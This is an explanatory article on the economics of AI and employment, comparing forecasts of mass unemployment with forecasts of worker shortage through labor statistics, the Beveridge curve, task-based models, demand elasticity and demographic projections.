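# Forecasts of mass unemployment and of worker shortage in the automation debate

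## The two forecasts and the measures needed to compare them

The debate over automation and employment is about what happens to paid work when machines take over tasks that people used to do. One forecast is that machines will leave too few jobs for the people who want them, and the opposite forecast is that there will be too few people to fill the jobs. Both are decades old, and artificial intelligence (AI) has revived them.

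In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, although Fortune (2026) noted that his framing had shifted considerably. In June 2026 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, told a conference in Paris that AI would cause a labor shortage, as Gioino (2026) reported in *‘AI is going to create a labor shortage’*.

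Economists read the latest US job statistics in opposite ways, so the statistics alone do not settle the matter. On December 4, 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had shed 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes economists' reactions. Carl Weinberg of the research firm High Frequency Economics found the report "awesomely strong" because, he argued, most people who wanted work already had it, which left employers few idle people to hire. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called the same report "shockingly weak" and pointed to how few industries were hiring.

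The unemployment rate can fall while employers cut jobs, because it depends on how many people are looking for work. In November the labor force shrank by about 178,000.

### Employment, unemployment and participation

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a monthly household survey to sort everyone aged 16 and over into three groups, which it defines in *The Employment Situation* (2026). Employed people did some paid work during the survey week, worked in their own business, or worked at least 15 unpaid hours in a family business. Unemployed people had no work that week, were available for it, and had made a specific effort to find it in the previous four weeks. Workers on temporary layoff who expect their employer to recall them also count as unemployed, even if they are not looking for work. Everyone else is outside the labor force. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect how a person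 is classified.

The main ratios follow from those three groups:

- labor force = employed + unemployed
- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labor force
- participation rate = labor force ÷ adult population
- employment-population ratio = employed ÷ adult population

In October 2026 the United States had 163.6 million employed people, 7.1 million unemployed people and 105.0 million adults outside the labor force. These figures give an unemployment rate of 4.1 percent, a participation rate of 61.9 percent and an employment-population ratio of 59.3 percent.

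In an imaginary town of 1,000 adults with roughly the same proportions, 595 have jobs, 25 are looking for work and 380 are doing neither. If AI systems take over the work of 60 people and nobody hires them again, the effect on the unemployment rate depends on what those 60 people do next.

| | Before | All 60 look for work | 30 look, 30 stop | All 60 stop looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 595 | 535 | 535 | 535 |
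| Unemployed | 25 | 85 | 55 | 25 |
| Outside the labor force | 380 | 380 | 410 | 440 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 13.7% | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Participation rate | 62.0% | 62.0% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Employment-population ratio | 59.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |

The town loses the same 60 jobs in each of the last three columns, but the unemployment rate ranges from 13.7 percent down to 4.5 percent. The rate could fall below its starting point if ten of the original 25 job-seekers stopped looking for work along with the 60 displaced workers. Unemployment would then be 15 people out of 550, or 2.7 percent. Only the employment-population ratio is the same however the displaced workers respond.

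The same thing can happen at national scale. With October's labor force, an unemployment rate of 10 percent, the bottom of Amodei's range, would mean 17.1 million unemployed people, ten million more than there were that month. If ten million people lost their jobs and all of them stopped looking for work, the unemployment rate would be 4.4 percent, and the participation rate would drop from 61.9 to 58.3 percent. Anyone who checked the forecast against the unemployment rate alone would conclude that it was wrong, despite the job losses.

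The agency also tracks people who want a job or more hours but are not counted as unemployed. In October, 6.0 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job. Of these, 1.6 million were available and had looked within the past year but not the past month, and 448,000 of that group had stopped because they believed there was no work for them. Another 4.8 million people were working part time because their employer had cut their hours or they could not find full-time work. Displacement could also appear there, as lost hours, without changing the unemployment rate.

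A falling participation rate is weak evidence of displacement by itself because people leave the labor force for many reasons, most obviously retirement. Ageing populations and stricter immigration policies are slowing the growth of the labor supply across the advanced economies, according to *AI will transform work. Demographics will define the labour market*, a World Economic Forum article from the recruitment companies Recruit and Indeed. The employment-population ratio for people aged 25 to 54 excludes most of the effect of retirement.

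When the labor supply grows more slowly, an economy also needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment from rising. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the macroeconomist Dean Baker put average US job growth over three months at 47,000 a month. He said this was enough by most estimates, with net immigration near zero. The same job growth might well be too low if immigration were faster.

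A single month's figures deserve little weight. The job count comes from a separate survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, and a monthly change must reach about 122,000 to be statistically significant. In the household survey, the threshold for a change in employment is about 650,000. November's loss of 6,000 jobs is far below the first threshold, and the fall of 178,000 in the labor force is small compared with the second, so sampling error could have produced the changes Weinberg and Long were arguing over.

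### Vacancies and the Beveridge curve

Unemployment is a count of people without jobs. To tell a lack of jobs from a lack of workers, one also needs a count of jobs without people. In its *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Technical Note*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics sets three conditions for a vacancy, which it calls a job opening. A specific position with work to do must exist, the job could start within 30 days, and the employer must be actively recruiting from outside. The vacancy rate is then

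vacancy rate = vacancies ÷ (employment + vacancies)

If the imaginary town starts with 30 vacancies, its vacancy rate is 30 out of 625, or 4.8 percent. The United States had 7.7 million vacancies in October 2026, or about 1.1 for every unemployed person, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.7 Million in October* (2026).

The definition of a vacancy does not take pay into account. An employer who advertises a job at a wage no one will accept still has a vacancy, so a high vacancy rate may mean that workers are scarce or only that employers are unwilling to pay more.

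When the unemployment rate is graphed against the vacancy rate, with a dot for each month, the dots tend to fall along a downward slope. Economists call this the Beveridge curve, after the British economist William Beveridge. In a boom, employers have many openings and few people are out of work, and in a slump the reverse is true. Around the 2001 recession, for example, the US vacancy rate fell from 3.8 percent in December 2000 to 2.7 percent a year later, while the unemployment rate rose from 3.9 to 5.7 percent (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2013).

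Vacancy data matter because unemployment can rise either when demand moves between industries or when spending falls overall, and the economists Abraham and Katz (1984) used them in *Cyclical Unemployment* to distinguish the two causes. David Lilien had argued that half or more of the fluctuations in postwar US unemployment came from demand moving between industries, which left workers stranded in the shrinking ones. His evidence was that unemployment was high when industries' growth rates differed widely. Abraham and Katz showed that an ordinary slump would produce the same correlation, since some industries suffer much more than others when spending falls.

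But the two explanations imply different changes in vacancies. If demand has merely moved between industries, the growing ones should have openings they cannot fill, so vacancies rise along with unemployment. If demand has fallen everywhere, vacancies drop. No comprehensive vacancy survey existed in 1984, so Abraham and Katz used an index of help-wanted advertisements in 51 big-city newspapers. Advertisements fell when industries' growth rates diverged, which pointed to slumps as the main cause.

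The same question applies to AI. People may be out of work because there is less work to do, or because the work has moved to places and occupations they cannot easily enter.

On the Beveridge curve, which plots vacancies against unemployment, a change in demand moves the economy along the curve, while a worse fit between workers and jobs shifts the whole curve outward, so that the same unemployment rate goes with more vacancies. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Measuring Job Openings in the U.S. Labor Market* that the relationship has not been steady over time and that many openings can indicate either full employment or mismatch. In *The Beveridge curve remains outward-shifted*, Poleg fitted a curve to the months from 2010 to 2019 and found that the vacancy rate since 2023 has averaged about 0.4 points above it. He adds that the gap does not show what caused it.

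### Four outcomes

Four positions on this chart correspond to the four main views of how AI will affect employment, and the next four sections discuss those views in the same order.

| Outcome | Unemployment rate | Vacancy rate | The view that expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Up | Down | AI will leave too few jobs |
| Shortage | Down | Up, with real wages rising | There will be too few workers |
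| Mismatch | Up | Up | Unemployment and shortages will rise together |
| Neither | Within its usual range | Within its usual range | No large change is coming soon |

The shortage row includes real wages, meaning pay after inflation, because employers who cannot find workers should start to outbid one another. The row describes a labor market in which wages have begun to rise but not enough to close the gap. Once they have risen enough, the extra vacancies disappear and the higher pay remains. November 2026 would not meet this part of the test, despite Weinberg's description of it. Rainey reported that hourly pay had risen 3.0 percent in a year and prices 3.7 percent, so real pay had fallen.

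The table sorts outcomes, not causes. An AI system that replaces clerks and a recession that closes shops both raise unemployment and lower vacancies, and an ageing population can produce a worker shortage without AI. To attribute an outcome to AI, researchers have to compare occupations by exposure (the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up) or find another way to separate AI's effect from other causes.

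The chart has no row for the case where unemployment and vacancies both fall. That can be good news, if employers and workers are finding each other more easily. It can also be displacement that the unemployment rate doesn't show, if employers stop recruiting and the people they let go stop looking for work. The employment-population ratio distinguishes the two cases, since it would fall sharply only in the second.

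The "neither" row depends on which range is treated as usual. The US unemployment rate stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent from March to October 2026. The vacancy rate has varied more over a longer period. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) charts it since January 2021, with a peak of 7.5 percent in March 2022, a low of 4.0 percent in December 2025 and 4.6 percent in October 2026. A forecaster who took that whole span as the usual range would have to call almost any vacancy rate normal.

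### Gross and net job loss

Gross job loss is the number of jobs destroyed over a period, and net job loss is that number minus the jobs created in the same period. A large gross loss can therefore accompany a net gain. According to a summary on the website New Space Economy, the World Economic Forum has projected that 92 million jobs will disappear and 170 million will appear by 2030, for a net gain of 78 million. A newspaper could accurately report this projection as either 92 million jobs lost or 78 million gained.

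Small net changes in employment normally result from much larger numbers of hires and departures. In October 2026, US employers hired 5.4 million people and 5.2 million left their jobs, a net gain of about 0.2 million. Most departures do not destroy a job. In July, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), 3.1 million of the 5.1 million people who left had quit, and the job survives when an employer replaces someone who quits. Employers laid off or discharged 1.7 million.

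With flows of that size, a figure for jobs lost to AI means little unless readers know whether it is gross or net. Gioino cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI is eliminating roughly 16,000 US jobs a month but doesn't specify which it is. A gross loss of that size would equal about 1 percent of July's layoffs, while a net loss would be substantial, equal to a third of the 48,000 jobs the economy added in an average month over the year before October.

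Layoff figures also miss some gross job losses. New Space Economy points out that a company can cut graduate hiring or leave posts empty without announcing an AI layoff. If it stops replacing people who quit, jobs disappear but the layoff rate doesn't change.

A net figure can hide a great deal of hardship. If AI destroys 60 clerical jobs in the town while construction of a data center creates 60 openings for electricians, the net change in jobs, filled and unfilled, is zero. But if none of the clerks can do electrical work and all of them keep looking for jobs, the town has 85 unemployed people and 90 vacancies, an unemployment rate of 13.7 percent and a vacancy rate of 14.4 percent.

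## The case that AI will leave too few jobs

The best-known forecast of displacement comes from Amodei, who heads a company that sells the technology. In a May 2025 interview with Axios, he forecast unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within one to five years and said AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs in the same period. Axios paraphrased both forecasts, but quoted him directly when he imagined a future in which doctors can cure cancer, the economy grows by 10 percent a year "and 20% of people don't have jobs". Axios presented this as one possible scenario.

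The predicted loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs is hard to reconcile with unemployment of up to 20 percent. Based on the October 2026 figures, an unemployment rate of 10 percent would add about 10 million job-seekers. If they all came from the lost half of entry-level white-collar jobs and none found other work, there would have to be about 20 million such jobs, or 12 percent of US employment. Reaching 20 percent unemployment in the same way would require about 54 million such jobs, a third of all employment, which is hard to believe. Unemployment that high would therefore require losses well beyond entry-level office work, either because senior staff lost their jobs too or because the people laid off cut their spending so much that other businesses shrank.

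In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeated the forecast about entry-level jobs with the same one-to-five-year window, and added that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. The essay's figure of 10 to 20 percent is his guess at annual economic growth. In July 2026 Fortune reported that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no material rise in US unemployment from AI, which the magazine described as in tension with Amodei's warnings. The window runs to May 2030, though, so the forecast could still come true.

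Amodei has since become less specific. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reported that he invoked the Jevons paradox at a press briefing in May 2026. The British economist William Stanley Jevons observed in the 19th century that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Amodei said that, in the same way, if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people can do the other 10 percent and get about ten times as much done. He then warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption". A month later, Amodei (2026) argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this speed may overwhelm the Jevons effect. He wrote of "a decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", without giving a number or a date.

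Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who is on leave at Anthropic, wrote that it is possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy" if researchers build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, quotes him.

The argument is that AI would make labor stop being scarce. Factories could buy more machines more easily than they could find more workers, so as machines multiplied, employers had to pay more for the people who ran them. An AI system that could do everything a worker does would remove that limit. Suppose a person takes an hour to check an insurance claim and an AI system can do it for $2. No employer would pay a person much more than $2 an hour to check claims, and if the same were true of every job, the price of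 computing would cap wages everywhere.

The unemployment rate might not show this, since people who could earn only $2 an hour may stop looking for work or keep working for very little. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Korinek and Suh for scenarios in which output doubles and wages collapse. The company planned for three possible levels of unemployment (about 5 percent, about 10 percent, and above any historical peak) and wrote that it could not confidently predict AI's capabilities even a few years ahead.

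Korinek was also one of four organizers of "We Must Act Now", a four-sentence statement released on July 13, 2026. The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and that the risks include "large-scale job displacement". More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed by the day of release, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that some executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had also signed. Two days after the release, Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) put the count at nearly 2,000.

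The statement doesn't estimate how many jobs could go or how likely the loss is, and it mentions "major gains in living standards" in the same sentence as the displacement. Axios observed that the organizers won such broad agreement, from Paul Krugman on the left to Tyler Cowen on the right, by keeping the text vague. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu explained his signature as a call to redirect research, because he thinks the pursuit of artificial general intelligence is in effect a plan to displace people. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". The list of names is good evidence that many leading economists take mass displacement seriously, but not of how likely they think it is.

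### Capability, adoption and new work

Tawil breaks the argument for mass unemployment into three premises:

- AI systems will be able to do the vast majority of the tasks in most white-collar jobs within a decade or sooner.
- Employers will prefer these systems and lay off large numbers of people.
- Too little new work will appear for the people who lose their jobs.

The evidence for the capability premise is strong. Tawil cites GDPval, a test that OpenAI built from 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. The tasks take seven hours on average, and the professionals who wrote and graded them average 14 years' experience. Expert judges compared the work of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, with that of human professionals on 220 of the tasks, and rated the model's work as good or better 83 percent of the time. A job also involves deciding what needs doing and taking responsibility for the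 result, so a high score on set tasks doesn't mean that a model could do the whole job.

The premise that employers will adopt AI rests mostly on cost. An AI system can work around the clock, and its owner pays no payroll tax or health insurance for it. Top lawyers often bill more than $1,000 an hour, so their clients could save a lot by using a substitute. Tawil expects employers to need people to direct and check AI systems in the short term, though, and he thinks therapists, judges, construction workers and food service workers are probably safe for now. Some economists expect adoption to take decades. Amodei accepts that many companies will be slow. He says this is why his window extends to five years, even though he expects AI to be able to do most jobs much sooner. He thinks startups with few employees will take customers from established companies that adopt AI too slowly.

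Axios expects companies to stop creating jobs first, then stop replacing people who leave, and only then replace their remaining workers with AI. If that is right, vacancies should fall well before layoffs rise.

Even if AI is capable and companies adopt it quickly, people won't necessarily run out of work. Machines have been taking over tasks for more than two centuries without causing permanent mass unemployment, so the argument depends heavily on the premise that too little new work will emerge for people.

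### What has to fail for labor demand to fall

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo developed a model for this question in papers published in 2018 and 2019. They treat production as a long list of tasks, each of which either people or machines can perform. In the simplest version, every task takes an equal share of spending, so labor's share of income equals the share of tasks that people do:

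total pay = output × share of tasks done by people

Suppose an economy has an output of 100 and people do 60 percent of the tasks. Total pay is 60. Automation then changes it in three ways.

1. Displacement: AI takes over a quarter of the tasks that people do, so their share falls from 60 to 45 percent. If nothing else changed, total pay would fall to 45.
2. The productivity effect: AI does those tasks more cheaply, so the economy produces more and spends more on the tasks that people still do. If output rises by 10 percent, total pay is 45 percent of 110, or 49.5.
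3. New tasks: the economy develops kinds of work that people do better than machines. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. To bring total pay back to 60, new tasks would have to raise labor's share from 45 to about 54.5 percent.

Total demand for labor falls if extra output and new tasks together don't create enough work to replace what automation displaces. The less wages fall in response, the more jobs are lost. Lower wages also make people cheaper relative to machines, which slows further automation.

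The productivity effect can fail when the new technology is barely better than the workers it replaces. Tawil gives the example of a store that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one attendant. Output per worker jumps, but shoppers gain little, and nobody needs the other three cashiers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

Amodei fears almost the opposite, an AI so productive that output soars while people have few tasks left. In the model, if the economy grew by 10 percent a year for five years, output would rise by 61 percent. Total pay would shrink only if labor's share of income fell by more than 38 percent, for example from 60 percent of income to about 37. Jobs could still disappear without such a fall, but then the people who kept theirs would earn much more. A forecast of both very fast growth and mass unemployment therefore implies either a collapse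 in labor's share or a large rise in pay for those still working, and either would be visible in the statistics.

### Demand elasticity

The productivity effect depends on how much more people buy when a product gets cheaper. For a single industry, the break-even point follows from a short calculation. The number of workers an industry needs is its output divided by output per worker. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor g and prices fall in proportion, so that the new price is the old price divided by g. If the demand elasticity is ε, and it stays the same as the price falls, sales rise by a factor of g^ε. Then

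jobs after ÷ jobs before = g^ε ÷ g = g^(ε − 1)

Imagine 100 accountants who each prepare 10 tax returns a month at $300 per return. AI lets each of them prepare 15, so g is 1.5, and the price falls to $200.

| Demand elasticity | Returns sold | Accountants needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 67 | −33% |
| 0.5 | 1,225 | 82 | −18% |
| 1 | 1,500 | 100 | None |
| 1.5 | 1,837 | 122 | +22% |

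Employment grows if the elasticity of demand is above 1, as with Jevons' coal, and shrinks if it is below 1. Larger productivity gains make both effects larger. In Amodei's example of a job that is 90 percent automated, productivity rises tenfold (g = 10). An elasticity of 0.5 would then eliminate 68 percent of the jobs, and an elasticity of 1.5 would more than triple them. Amodei remarks that people would get ten times as much done, but jobs would be lost unless customers bought at least that much more.

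Real industries differ from this calculation, mostly in ways that leave their own workers worse off. Prices fall in proportion only if wages are the sole cost and competition forces companies to pass on all the savings. If companies keep the savings as profit, the price stays at $300, nobody buys more returns, and a third of the accountants lose their jobs whatever the elasticity. Elasticity can also fall as a product gets cheaper, because a household needs only one tax return a year. But customers who save $100 on a tax return can spend it on something else, which creates work elsewhere. An industry can lose jobs for decades while total employment grows, as farming did.

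The calculation also leaves out the possibility that AI will do the extra work that growing demand creates. Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, simulated a labor market of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. At 70 percent of the human wage, AI raised the unemployment rate by the following amounts, averaged over 30 runs for each elasticity:

| Demand elasticity facing each firm | Rise in unemployment rate (percentage points) |
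|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.7 |
| 8 | 0.3 |

All these elasticities are above 1, where the industry formula would predict more jobs. The simulated firms grew, from 250 positions to 312 at an elasticity of 2, but AI systems ended up in about a third of the positions. People kept their jobs only when firms grew enough to have positions for both them and the AI systems. The elasticities can't be used directly in the industry formula, because a single firm can win customers from its rivals by cutting its price, so it usually faces more elastic demand than its industry does.

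Fofanah's most surprising result is that unemployment rose more when AI was more expensive. When AI cost exactly as much as a person, unemployment rose by 9.2 percentage points, although no firm dismissed anyone. Firms had less reason to expand, and AI systems won many of the openings because they could apply to several firms at once and people could not. Even when each AI system could apply to only one firm per period, unemployment rose by 8.5 points. Fofanah cautions that the parameters are stylized and wages are fixed, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to a real economy. Nearly a third of the simulated workers were unemployed after AI arrived, a far higher rate than in any normal labor market.

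### Why firms might automate too much

Workers are also customers, so a company that replaces its staff reduces spending on its own products and its competitors'. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) built a model in which firms automate too much even though each can see exactly how much demand its layoffs will destroy.

A firm keeps all the savings from automation but suffers only part of the resulting loss in sales. Suppose a worker earns $100 and AI can do the same work for $30, so the firm saves $70. The displaced worker recovers 30 percent of the lost income through a new job or government benefits, and workers spend half of their income on this industry's products. Each layoff then costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that made the layoff loses only $3.50 of that, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

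In the model, a firm doesn't automate everything because fitting AI to harder and harder tasks costs more and more. Suppose that cost rises by $1 for each additional percent of the workforce that the firm replaces. Each firm then replaces 66.5 percent of its workers, the point where the integration cost reaches $66.50. The ten firms together would earn the most if each stopped at 35 percent. Automation would then add about $6.10 per original job to each firm's profit, against about $1.20 when all of them go to 66.5 percent. But each firm does better by going further, whatever the others do. A monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it would bear the whole loss in sales. With very many firms, the rate would be 70 percent, twice the jointly best level, which matches Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' own illustration.

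They also tested remedies within the model. Retraining and giving workers shares in the firm narrowed the gap without closing it, and a universal basic income left the incentive to automate unchanged. Only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that automating the task imposes on other firms, reduced automation to the level that is best for the firms jointly. Anthropic similarly argues that a company that slows down alone "simply cedes the market" to those that do not, so any rules on the pace of displacement would have to apply to everyone.

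The trap depends on displaced workers having trouble replacing their income. If they recovered all of it, no sales would be lost and the firms' choices would be efficient. So Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show how competition would worsen a shortage of new work, but they assume the shortage rather than show that it will happen. Their basic model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products and that wages can't fall. They report that relaxing these assumptions shrinks or delays the problem but doesn't remove it.

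### Would people get the new work?

The main objection to this argument is that previous technologies also destroyed jobs and people found others. Assuming that the amount of work is fixed is a mistake economists call the "lump of labor" fallacy. Amodei himself notes that about 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and that the share has fallen to low single digits because workers moved to factories and later to offices. Tawil notes that by 2018 about three in five jobs were in occupations that had emerged since 1940.

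Those who expect mass unemployment reply that AI may do the new jobs as well. In the task model, new tasks help workers only if people do them better or more cheaply than machines. Tractors couldn't do factory work, so factories hired the people who left the farms. Amodei argues that AI is coming to match the general range of human thinking, which would make it good at jobs that don't exist yet. It would also make it harder to switch fields. A graduate who can't find entry-level work in finance, consulting or law can normally try another of these fields because they require similar abilities, but that wouldn't help if AI took over all three at once.

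Amodei also argues that the gaps in AI's abilities will close unusually fast. People often keep their jobs because a machine can't do some part of the work, such as loading its own raw material. But AI companies can collect examples of what a model does badly and train the next one on them. He treats the speed of AI's arrival separately, conceding that it makes the transition more painful but doesn't stop the labor market from eventually recovering. The case for permanent job loss therefore depends on how much human work AI can do.

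Comparative advantage is a serious counterargument. Even if AI is better than people at everything, computing power is limited, so it makes sense to use AI where its lead is largest and hire people for the rest. Amodei answers that if AI is thousands of times more productive, the trouble of dealing with people may outweigh what they can contribute, and that human wages could be very low in any case. The second point is stronger, because comparative advantage implies that people would have useful work but not that they could live on the pay. If he is right, the danger is closer to the collapse in wages that Korinek describes than to 20 percent unemployment.

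He is less sure about work where customers want a human, such as therapy, though he doubts there is enough of it to employ nearly everyone. He thinks physical jobs will last only a little longer, because AI will speed up the development of robots.

In Amodei's account of farming, wages kept rising, and perhaps the number of farmers too, even while machines did 90 percent of the work, because the tenth that farmers still did became more valuable. Farm employment fell steeply only once machines did almost everything. If AI follows the same path, workers could do well for years before demand for them collapsed, so pay and employment in the early years would look much the same whether or not a collapse was coming.

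New work has not always appeared soon enough to replace lost jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research by Autor and colleagues (2024), who found that automation had displaced workers at a growing rate for about 40 years and that new kinds of work had sometimes lagged behind. According to Tawil, many thousands of artisan hand-weavers in early 19th-century Britain lost wages and jobs to the mechanized loom.

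## The case that there will be too few workers

People expect a shortage of workers for two independent reasons. Many labor economists expect one because birth rates have fallen, a large generation is retiring and immigration policies have become stricter. Jeff Bezos and some technology investors expect one because they think AI will make more projects worth doing than there are people to do them. AI is a possible remedy for the demographic shortage but the cause of the one Bezos expects.

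### Births, retirements and immigration

David Autor, a labor economist at MIT, argued in a 2024 paper on AI and middle-class jobs that unless immigration policy changes massively, the United States and similarly wealthy nations "will run out of workers before we run out of jobs". Ivanova (2024), in *Top labor economist says don’t believe the AI doom narrative*, quotes him calling this "a demographic fact" rather than a prediction, because everyone who will turn 30 in 2053 is already alive.

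The forecast of a worker shortage rests only partly on fact. The number of 30-year-olds in 2053 depends on migration as well as on past births, the number of workers depends on who wants a job and when older people retire, and the number of jobs isn't a demographic quantity.

Births have fallen so far that two-thirds of people live in countries with fewer than two births per two adults, according to Geruso and Spears in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026). Without immigration, those populations will eventually shrink. Japan, China and South Korea have among the lowest birth rates, between 0.46 and 0.63 births a year for every 100 people, against a world average of 1.71. The United Nations expects such countries to have 20 to 30 percent fewer people in 2050 than in 2023, as Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues report in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026). People aged 65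 and over would make up 30 to 40 percent of the population, and 60 percent of workers would be 45 or older.

The United States is ageing more slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the labor force would grow by 0.4 percent a year from 2022 to 2032, reaching 170.7 million. Its model assumes full employment in 2032, so it can't show whether the country will have a shortage of workers or of jobs.

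*The Rising Storm* (2024), by the labor data company Lightcast, warned of a US deficit of about 6 million workers by 2032. It expected the participation rate to drop from 62.5 to 60.4 percent, mainly because the baby boomers are retiring. The deficit is the number of extra workers the country would have if participation stayed at the 2024 rate. If 170.7 million people are 60.4 percent of adults, there are 282.6 million adults, and 62.5 percent of them would be 176.6 million, or 5.9 million more. The calculation doesn't include how many workers employers will want or what wage they will offer.

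About a year later, Grieser and Hetrick of Lightcast revised the forecast in an update that kept the title *The Rising Storm*. They still expected the labor force to grow by 2034, but by only about 3.5 million instead of 6.4 million, because fewer working-age immigrants were arriving. They also corrected a chart that had combined data from different periods. It had shown the population growing eight times as fast as the labor force, but the true ratio was closer to four to one.

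Two other projections are easy to confuse with Lightcast's because the headline numbers are close. In *Aging Baby Boomers are America's real labor problem, not AI* (2026), Gudell, chief economist at the job site Indeed, reports Indeed's projection that the US labor force could shrink by nearly 6 million by 2032. In *The US Economy Needs 5.25 Million Additional Workers* (2025), the Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce found a need for 5.25 million more workers with education beyond high school.

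| Projection | Headline figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 6.4 million more, 2022–2032 | Growth of the labor force |
| Lightcast | 6 million deficit by 2032 | Extra workers if participation had not fallen |
| Gudell | Nearly 6 million fewer by 2032 | Decline in the labor force |
| Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce | 5.25 million needed by 2032 | Educated workers retiring, minus those entering, plus new jobs |

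Georgetown's forecast is the only one of the four that includes demand for workers, but most of the shortage it predicts comes from retirements. Georgetown expects 18.4 million educated workers to retire between 2024 and 2032 and 13.8 million to enter the labor market, a gap of 4.6 million. New jobs add only 685,000 to that gap. The total is right only if employers replace every retiree with someone equally qualified, and an employer who gives half of a retired analyst's work to an AI system may not hire a replacement.

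Lightcast and Georgetown also disagree about which workers will be scarce. Georgetown says 4.5 million of the 5.25 million workers in its projected shortage will need at least a bachelor's degree. Lightcast thinks graduates are plentiful and the shortages will come in jobs that don't require a degree. It calculates that between February 2019 and August 2024 the labor force over 25 gained 4.5 million people with a bachelor's degree and lost 800,000 without one. If AI displaces office workers first, as Amodei expects, it would ease Georgetown's shortage much more than Lightcast's.

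Immigration has already made the official projection inaccurate. In October 2026 the US labor force was 170.7 million, the size the Bureau had projected for 2032. Lightcast attributes all the growth between 2019 and 2024 to foreign-born workers. Grieser and Hetrick think the official count is now too high, because the Bureau adjusted its population estimates in early 2025 for a wave of immigration that has since reversed. Autor's condition about immigration matters a great deal because a change in immigration policy can add or remove millions of workers within a few years, while a change in births takes nearly two decades to affect the labor force.

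### Fewer workers, but also fewer customers

A smaller workforce leads to a shortage only if it can't produce what customers want to buy. The economics blogger Noah Smith points out that people create demand for labor as well as supplying it, and thinks this is probably why immigration usually has almost no effect on wages. By the same reasoning, a shrinking population reduces demand for labor as well as supply.

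Suppose a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 work. If the population ages, so that 60 workers retire without successors while the number of adults stays the same, the remaining 540 must supply what 600 did, provided the retirees spend as much as before. Output per worker would have to rise by 11 percent to make up for it, or about 1 percent a year over a decade. If the town instead shrank to 500 adults and 300 workers, there would be no shortage, because half as many workers would serve half as many customers.

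The same calculation makes Lightcast's deficit look much less alarming. Offsetting a fall in participation from 62.5 to 60.4 percent requires output per worker to rise by 3.5 percent, or about 0.4 percent a year from 2024 to 2032. US productivity has normally grown faster than that. However, productivity gains that go to supplying retirees can't also raise workers' living standards.

The average doesn't reflect changes in what people buy. An older population needs fewer teachers and more nurses, and productivity may not rise in the industries where demand does. Gudell argues that AI can take over a nurse's paperwork but not bedside care. Lightcast expects health care and construction to be among the industries hit hardest by shortages. Grieser and Hetrick add that automating manual work requires robots, and that there are too few engineers and technicians to build and install them in time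 to relieve the shortages soon. The demographic forecast is therefore more convincing for care than for the economy as a whole.

### Ageing as a cause of automation

Employers who can't find young workers have a reason to buy machines, and inventors have a reason to design them. Forecasts of a demographic shortage usually treat technology instead as something that may or may not arrive in time. In *Demographics and Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) tested the link between a shortage of young workers and automation in the case of industrial robots.

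In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, people under about 55 do most of the manual work in factories, and older workers do more of the supporting work. When there are fewer younger workers for each older one, manual work becomes more expensive, and replacing it with machines saves more money. The two economists compared 60 countries by how much the ratio of people over 55 to people aged 21 to 55 would rise between 1990 and 2025. Where the ratio rose by ten percentage points more, factories and other industrial employers added 1.6 more robots per thousand workers between 1993 and 2014. The average increase was about 3 robots per thousand workers. Ageing alone accounted for about 35 percent of the differences between countries in how many robots they added.

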